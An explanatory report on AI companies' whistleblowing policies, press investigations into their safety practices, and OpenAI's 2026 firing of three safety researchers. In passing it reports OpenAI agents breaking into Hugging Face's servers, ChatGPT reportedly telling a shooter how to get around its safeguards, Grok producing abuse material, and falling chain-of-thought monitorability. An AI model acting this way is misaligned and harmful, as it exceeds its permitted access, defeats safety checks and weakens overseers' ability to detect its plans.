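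Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026. According to its survey response in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The Index is a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, and the Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic also told the Institute that breaches of law and company rules are covered by a separate internal policy, which outsiders can't read.

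Because Anthropic's public policy is tied to the RSP, Anthropic can change what counts as a breach by rewriting the RSP. Version 3.0 replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a weaker one that depends partly on what competitors do, and the Institute's reviewers criticized the change. It makes a breach harder to show for an employee who thinks Anthropic should pause, even if the danger is the same. Anthropic has kept revising the document since, and the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. OpenAI's category of safety concerns avoids this problem because it doesn't require a breach of anything.

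The Institute gave Anthropic full marks for protecting reports to regulators and outside AI safety bodies, but zero for protecting disclosures to the media, for deadlines and for a right of appeal. Anthropic said in its survey response that its agreements contain no non-disparagement or confidentiality terms that could deter people from disclosing AI risks.

AIWI praised Anthropic for being the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The point about scandal is fair. But California's SB 53, which requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, took effect within weeks, and in the same month OpenAI released a revised policy that links to the law. The law probably influenced both companies.

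### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies has published a full whistleblowing policy.

Google's public code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind staff, lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index, Google described several more detailed internal policies. It said these cover safety concerns even when no rule has been broken, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements to regulators. Google also acknowledged that some of its agreements have clauses that could limit public disclosure, though not reports inside the company or to a regulator. It reported no changes in 2026. An evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three, according to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*.

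Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is not public. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was also developing rules for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework, with an anonymous option. As described, all such reports would ultimately reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, even if the complaint was about the Chief AI Officer.

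Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, will probably matter more to its staff than any draft rule. After she published a critical memoir, Meta invoked a non-disparagement agreement she had made when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The 2024 letter asked companies to abandon this kind of agreement, though her case isn't about frontier AI.

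xAI told the Future of Life Institute in the Winter 2025 survey that it had a non-public policy covering violations of law. Staff could report anonymously, but the policy specified no technical measures to protect them, no deadlines and no particular forms of retaliation that it prohibited. It protected external disclosures only if they went to a competent regulator. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey.

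### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and whistleblowing scholars. It asks companies to publish their whole whistleblowing policy ("Level 1" transparency) and evidence of how well it works ("Level 2"), such as the number of reports, their outcomes, the number of retaliation complaints and how satisfied the whistleblowers were. AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets. This seems right, so the objection companies make to disclosures by staff does not apply to publishing the policy.

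Only OpenAI had published its reporting policy when the campaign began, and Anthropic followed five months later. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, didn't respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wouldn't name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it.

AIWI also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts, including a San Francisco employment lawyer and a business ethicist who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and sent OpenAI the findings before the revision came out. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the new version at least partly addresses 8 of the organization's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy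 when the findings arrived, so AIWI's influence is uncertain.

Serious gaps remain. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing a good reason, and an internal promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. OpenAI's policy offers no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the executives it might have to investigate.

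AIWI recommends that insiders talk to an independent lawyer before using an internal channel for anything serious. It cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme, in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. However, about three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers also reported internally first, so this group would account for most retaliation even if internal reporting carried no extra risk.

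### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The July 2026 edition of the index uses evidence collected up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute scored 29 features of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10. Most of the features come from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the institute added some specific to AI. The features fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group averages. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

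Outside experts then graded each company's governance as a whole, including its policy, its legal structure and how it had treated critics. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't match their policies. They made that judgement before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

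The gap between xAI and the others is probably real, at least as a measure of what xAI has disclosed, but the differences among the top three are too small to be meaningful. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators, although the January 2026 policy explicitly provides for this. It also gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI couldn't find in the same policy. These two discrepancies offset each other, but either alone would change the gap between OpenAI and Google.

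Google's score also rests largely on its own survey answers. On protection for disclosures to the media, the Institute gave Google 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. Yet in the Winter 2025 survey, all three had chosen the same answer, that they fully protect people who go to outsiders such as regulators or journalists when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose it even though its published policy listed leaks as something to report, and its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Such an answer is poor evidence of what a policy says about the press. A company can therefore score higher by keeping its policy private, because nobody can check its answers against the text.

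Nor are AIWI's assessments and the Institute's scores fully independent of each other, because AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies.

### The policies against the four demands

| Company | No gag clauses | Anonymous channel | Open criticism | Last-resort disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly met: standard clauses gone, mutual ones remain, and OpenAI still controls share sales | Partly met: anonymous line and free access to regulators, but no independent expert body | Partly met: encourages internal debate, while confidentiality terms limit public criticism | Not met outside the EU |
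| Anthropic | Mostly met, by its own account | Partly met: anonymous line for RSP breaches, and protection for reports to regulators and outside safety bodies | Unclear from the published policy | Not met in the published policy |
| Google DeepMind | Partly met: some clauses may limit public disclosure | Partly met, by its own account | Unclear | Claimed in a survey, with no public text |
| Meta | Not met: it enforces a non-disparagement agreement | Partly met: has a hotline, and was still developing AI rules in mid-2026 | Not met, judging by the Wynn-Williams case | No published protection |
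| xAI | No public information | Partly met: anonymous reports without specified technical safeguards | No public information | Not met: protects only reports to regulators |

Companies have moved furthest on the demands that leave executives in control of decisions and information, such as dropping gag clauses and opening hotlines. Letting staff publish confidential evidence after an internal process fails would take away some of that control, and no frontier developer has published a general promise to allow it. No company has clearly adopted the independent expert body either, although it could review secret evidence without giving it to the press.

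OpenAI and Anthropic both reached level 2 on the scale of responses by publishing a policy, but it is unclear how much the letter influenced them. OpenAI published its policy four months after the letter, but only three months after the SEC complaint about its contracts became public. By the time of the 2026 changes, the companies also had to comply with California's law. The letter's clearest contribution may have been to put what staff wanted in writing before legislators and campaigners took up the subject.

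### What staff say about the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and found that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. In an anonymous survey, one insider wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took internal whistleblowing training. If that is true, learning how to report could mark an employee as a potential troublemaker. AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed on the campaign page where it presents these findings.

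AIWI's 2026 survey, developed with Coventry University, is more systematic. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank the companies. All questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so AIWI screens out impostors by controlling how it recruits people and asking things only an insider would know. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, even though it promises "no metadata collection" in the same invitation, and this contradiction might well deter cautious employees from taking part.

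Surveys like this can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust the reporting channel, the true share is 20%. But if 20% of those 200 answer the survey and only 5% of the others do, there will be 40 responses from each group, and distrust will appear to affect half the staff. If the distrustful are so frightened that only 1% of them answer, the figure will be about 5%. People who reply to a whistleblower support group probably differ from their colleagues, but it isn't obvious in which direction.

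The companies could find out much more easily than outsiders whether staff feel safe raising concerns, since they can survey everyone. The Future of Life Institute says best practice is an anonymized survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the companies' reporting cultures includes no such survey.

### Evidence that anyone uses them

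Almost no public evidence shows how often employees use these channels. The Future of Life Institute gave every company zero for measuring its system's effectiveness and for independent certification. It gives zero whenever it has no information, so some companies may be collecting these figures privately. Anthropic has come closest to sharing them. It has committed to monitoring its system and to internal and external reviews, and AIWI noted that it informally shared some usage information during a review of the RSP with METR. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to publishing regular statistics.

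Some companies in other industries publish statistics about their whistleblowing cases. A 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies did so, mostly in their annual reports.

A count of reports would still be hard to interpret by itself. Zero reports might mean that nothing was wrong, that nobody trusted the hotline, or that people raised problems with their team, which OpenAI's policy tells them to do first. More useful figures would be how many safety concerns reached the board, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who raised them still worked at the company a year later.

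## Investigative reporting on safety practices and what followed it

Reports to a company hotline usually stay secret, but when a journalist publishes a story based on a tip, often with the company's reply, outsiders can follow what the company does next. Press investigations are therefore a better record than hotline reports of whether speaking up about safety changes anything.

### AIWI's count of anonymous disclosures

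AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and has published summaries of the 16 it classed as AI safety. According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, it searched for all known whistleblowing at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70 cases, and focused on those about AI safety or frontier developers. It worked from public material such as news articles and congressional records, and did not ask the companies for their side. It has not explained how it picked the 30.

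AIWI uses "AI safety" broadly. Three of the 16 cases concern sexual content, including material involving children. Two are about OpenAI's shortened safety testing and Meta's alleged use of a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model on public benchmarks. One concerns changes to the instructions behind xAI's chatbot, Grok, which then produced antisemitic posts. Two more cover OpenAI dissolving its seven-person Mission Alignment team and the departure of half of xAI's founders. Three are about government use of AI, and two about how OpenAI treated leakers and critics. The last three concern Sam Altman's honesty with OpenAI's board, the company's reluctance to publish research on job losses, and slow progress on Stargate, its data centre project.

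Some sources worked outside the AI labs, and some were named. The story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon relied on six people, including senior government officials. The story about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics relied largely on named leaders of those nonprofits and on Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who publicly criticized the company.

AIWI attributes six of the cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI, plus two for Meta and one for Anthropic. Google DeepMind doesn't appear. A count of leaks can't show whether that is because the company is run more safely, its staff talk less, or reporters have fewer contacts there.

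AIWI also counts consequences loosely. It notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after The Washington Post published former employees' accounts of Grok's sexual content in February 2026. Police rarely plan a raid that quickly, and AIWI credits an earlier story with setting off the French investigation. For most of the 16 cases, it lists bad publicity or letters from politicians but no specific change in the company's safety practices.

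### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, or losing their vested equity under the exit terms that Vox had exposed four days earlier.

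One source complained that nobody had defined the promise. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, or 5 a year for four years. On the loosest reading the source described, the team could get 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already answered a similar public complaint from Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, by writing that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. But by the time the Fortune story appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its remaining members. Fortune (2024) reported that August that more safety researchers had left over the summer.

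In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This supports what Kahn's sources said. The figure also fits the early years of the loosest reading, so OpenAI could have argued that it was still on schedule if it hadn't closed the team before the end of the first year. Fortune's story gets a response level of 0 because OpenAI neither answered it nor restored the computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and one of the few people who could have insisted, had just left.

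### One week of tests for GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o, which it had launched in May. GPT-4o was the first big trial of OpenAI's new procedure for detecting catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Three people said that safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

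A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that they took place in a single week and said the timing was "squeezed", but that a week was enough to complete them. According to this person, the team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that OpenAI would release an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if anything alarming turned up.

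Both sides therefore agreed on the main fact but not on whether it mattered. Even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that leaders had treated the new procedure as an afterthought the first time it got in the way of a launch. That is a reasonable worry for later, more dangerous models. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but said it would allow more time in future, a promise that puts the story at level 1.

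### Days of tests in 2025

Nine months later the Financial Times reported that testers were getting even less time. Its eight sources included someone who was testing o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the main comparison, that evaluators had six months for GPT-4 and now had days, sometimes less than a week. If that is right, OpenAI's promise of more time lasted less than a year, though the two newspapers may not have been counting exactly the same tests.

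OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness, since software can run in an afternoon what used to take people weeks. But one of the paper's sources said that GPT-4's testers had not discovered some dangerous capabilities until two months into their work. Automated tests check for what their designers thought of in advance, so they may not replace two months of people trying things.

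The Financial Times also made two more specific allegations, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI had tested unfinished versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical. The newspaper also alleged that OpenAI had skipped a demanding test on its newer models, in which the company trains a model further on a subject such as biology to find out how much it could help a determined misuser. Outsiders could partly check this claim, because OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that no standard requires the test.

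METR, an outside evaluator, gave some support to the claim that testing was rushed. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. This confirms that one outside evaluator was rushed, but it provides little information about OpenAI's own tests.

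This story is also at level 1. AIWI credits it with reshaping debate and prompting scrutiny from Congress, but lists no change at OpenAI.

### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. Global News ran the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example of acceptable output was telling a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". But the rules forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

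Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent it questions, before the story was published. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. He also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. Meta had no comment on a rule that let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people".

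AIWI lists among the responses to the leak a letter to AI companies from 44 state attorneys general, a Senate investigation and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office quotes the leaked rules and "again" urges the company to keep minors away from its chatbots, so Markey had made the request before. The leak let him quote Meta's own words, which are much harder to dismiss than a senator's general concern.

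The story reached level 2 because Meta rewrote its rules. AIWI also reports that the company overhauled its policies on teenagers' use of chatbots. That might count as level 3 if outsiders could test the chatbots and find a difference, but Meta refused to give Reuters even the revised document.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest case of 2026 began with a disagreement inside OpenAI. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. On 10 February 2026, the same person, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia,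 most of them at a school. The Journal published its story later that month.

OpenAI confirmed the ban. In a statement carried by The Republic, it said that it refers users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It said it had not seen credible or imminent planning in this case. After the shooting, its employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

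Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, whereas *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a group of staff who debated making a report and decided against it. Lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to call the police. OpenAI denies this. If the lawsuits are right, employees used the internal route as they should have and were overruled by people responsible for the company's image, but if Quiroz-Gutierrez's version is right, a group of staff misjudged a hard case.

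Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to them promising that the company would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who return, and keep revising its criteria for referrals. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the name. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" and would report the original account under them today.

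That last claim makes it harder to say what the press achieved. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the Journal's story, the story can't have caused that change, though the argument among staff in June may have. Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that OpenAI wouldn't say when it made the change, even when asked repeatedly. Everything else came after the story, under pressure from a government that was openly considering legislation. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister also wanted the company to recheck a full year of flagged messages.

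Altman apologized to the town in April. On April 28, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which described its referral process, including the looser rule that a user need not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. In October the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals have risen.

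The published policy makes this level 2. There is some evidence for level 3, since at least one referral is publicly known. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian authorities arrested him. But OpenAI already had a policy of reporting imminent threats, and one arrest doesn't show that it now reports more of them. The case also illustrates the risk of a lower threshold for reporting. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

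British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI has been much readier to make commitments than to release evidence. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Days later, a Mother Jones journalist revealed some of the conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI has since gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order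 for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

### Why some stories moved companies further

| Investigation | Main evidence | What a full remedy would take | Response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing promise, 2024 | Half a dozen anonymous sources | A large share of scarce chips | 0 |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Three anonymous sources; OpenAI confirmed the one-week schedule | Later launches | 1 |
| Shortened tests, 2025 | Eight anonymous sources | Later launches | 1 |
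| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Internal document, which Meta confirmed | New rules and stricter chatbots | 2 |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Accounts of a staff debate; OpenAI confirmed the ban | More reviewers and more calls to the police | 2, perhaps 3 |

Leaked documents seem to make reporting more likely to change a company's policies. Meta changed its rules within weeks of Reuters' first questions, and OpenAI had likewise changed its exit agreements after the Vox stories. In both cases, reporters had the text of the rules or agreements.

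Still, documents are neither necessary nor enough for a story to have an effect. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI confirmed the essential facts itself, so the Journal's story depended little on what its sources could prove. For a December 2025 story on OpenAI's reluctance to publish research about AI's economic harms, WIRED's sources had an internal memo from the company's chief strategy officer, but the only effect AIWI lists is that other outlets picked the story up.

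Reports of harm to children bring in the authorities, whether or not documents support them. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that users were asking Grok for child sexual abuse material and that Grok sometimes produced it. xAI had filed no reports in 2024 with the US clearing house for such material, while other companies filed 67,000 AI-related ones. AIWI credits the story with criminal investigations in France and Malaysia and regulatory action in Britain and Australia, though the many sexual deepfakes that Grok produced in public that December probably contributed too. Officials could act because child sexual abuse material, unlike minimal safety testing, is already illegal almost everywhere. But AIWI lists no policy change at xAI, so official attention doesn't guarantee that a company will reform.

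As with the exit agreements, how much a company would lose by giving way may matter at least as much. Meta could delete a few paragraphs in an afternoon. Giving a safety team a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power, or holding back every model for an extra month, would have hurt OpenAI's business. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the stories about testing and computing power all lacked documents, described no victims and involved remedies that would have hurt the business. A leaked memo showing that executives knowingly cut a safety test short would be the most informative case. If the developer then delayed its next launch, documents would matter more than the table suggests.

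### What reporters cannot check

Reporters with a copy of Meta's rules can check what they say, but reporters told that o3's tests weren't thorough enough can't rerun them and have to find more people who say the same thing. Those people often work together and share a grievance, so eight sources may provide less evidence than eight independent observations would. Kahn's sources agreed that the Superalignment team was short of computing power, but one disagreed with the others about when the problem began. That source said it had been there from the start, which suggests ordinary neglect. The others thought it had worsened after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which suggests punishment.

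Companies' assurances are no easier to check. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told The Washington Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed". Readers of the Financial Times story had to decide whether to believe unnamed testers or a named executive with an obvious interest in the answer.

### Hunting for leakers

Companies also try to identify people who talk to reporters. The Information reported in February 2026, based on a single anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal documents, email and Slack messages. Staff gave it a news article, and it searched for matching internal text and listed who had access to that text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called on OpenAI to be open about the practice, and legal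 scholars questioned whether it complied with California labour law.

Invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and an article draws on three documents, which 400, 200 and 100 people have opened. If access to each were unrelated, the number of people expected to have opened all three by chance would be

4,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.5.

People on the same team open the same files, so a list of everyone who had seen all the leaked material would include more people than the leaker, but it would still be short enough to interview everyone on it. A reporter can spoil the search by using several sources, since then no single person needs to have seen everything.

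Leaking a document is riskier for a source than sharing a recollection, because hundreds of people may know that testing felt rushed but only a few opened a particular memo. If documents are also what gets companies to change, better leak detection will remove the most effective disclosures first and leave the press with more stories like the one about o3. Mark MacGann, who gave journalists more than 100,000 records from Uber, said in a webinar covered by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that leaks on that scale are "just not going to happen anymore" because employers watch their staff so closely. He wants technical tools that let whistleblowers deliver and verify material anonymously.

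### Licensing deals with news publishers

Many of the outlets that investigate AI companies also license their journalism to them. The Financial Times signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in April 2024. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed one in May that the Journal reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media announced its own agreement with OpenAI a week after Vox's second story on the exit agreements. Condé Nast, which publishes the New Yorker and WIRED, signed with OpenAI that August, and The Washington Post did so in April 2025. Reuters has licensed its news to Meta since October 2024.

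A publisher that wants its contract renewed may go easy on the customer. An editor could assign one fewer reporter to the subject, without any executive having to kill a finished story. The incentive is modest for a large group like News Corp, where $50 million a year is about half a percent of annual revenue of roughly $10 billion. It could be much stronger for a small publisher that is losing readers to chatbots.

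There is little direct evidence that the deals have softened coverage, and they haven't stopped critical reporting altogether. The Financial Times published its story on shortened testing a year after signing with OpenAI, and The Wall Street Journal broke the Tumbler Ridge story 21 months after its owner, News Corp, signed. The New Yorker also investigated Altman, and Reuters exposed Meta's rules, after their publishers had signed. But published stories can't show whether there were others that nobody pursued. A fair test would compare how often outlets ran critical investigations before and after signing, with outlets that never signed as a control.

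Publishers reply that their business staff negotiate the contracts and have no say over the newsroom. Vox discloses its parent company's OpenAI partnership in its AI coverage and says its reporting is editorially independent. Disclosure alerts readers to the possible conflict, but it doesn't show them which stories an editor turned down. Some publishers have the opposite conflict. The New York Times, for example, has been suing OpenAI over copyright since December 2023 and stands to gain if the company looks bad.

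## Dismissals of employees who raised safety concerns

Reporters who investigate AI companies rely on employees, whom the companies can dismiss. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. All three deny misconduct. OpenAI's public statements over the following days didn't identify the information.

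### The researchers and the METR investigation

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes their work at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni both worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitorability is how well a developer can detect a model's plans to misbehave by reading that reasoning. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra series. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and a petition signed by 394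 OpenAI employees popularized it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident for six days. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says the two groups' report helped show the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, but that the groups called their own investigation "brief". Many safety researchers wanted evaluators to get more access.

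OpenAI seemed to agree. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that the firings came two days after the signing. Koch runs AIWI and campaigns for whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but the dates are correct.

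### What each side says happened

OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, it told reporters that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, that each had violated company policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and got no direct answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

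The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean it suspected him of leaking intellectual property. He says he never leaked any, that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that board members and senior executives knew about and supported his work with other companies.

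Wang's case concerns an email in an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that IT failed to do so. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, because her inbox and the executive's appeared as one, and told the executive within minutes.

All three also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique behind the Astra model that worried security experts. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs, which would have given them a reason not to leak it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure.

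These accounts contradict each other less than their angry tone suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the email. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Someone in that position could sincerely believe he was following the company's norms while breaking a written rule. There may therefore have been violations, as OpenAI says, that nobody would normally lose a job over, as the researchers say.

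Much of this would be easy to check. IT records would show whether Wang asked for the access to be removed, and the executive's inbox would show how quickly she reported the mistake. METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment. It depends on OpenAI for access, so it has a good reason to stay out of the dispute.

### What the letter asked for

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and not to use the firings as an excuse to drop METR or narrow its access. They also asked it not to pursue developments that would make frontier models harder to monitor, to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to write down how employees may work with external organisations "so that no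 one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

They didn't ask for their jobs back or for an independent review of the dismissals, which made the letter easy for OpenAI to accept. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that on 9 October OpenAI repeated publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Those replies are statements, so the letter is at level 1.

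Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the case looked like OpenAI firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both inquiries concern the safety of the companies' AI systems, not the dismissals, though investigators with a subpoena could question the three researchers.

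### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

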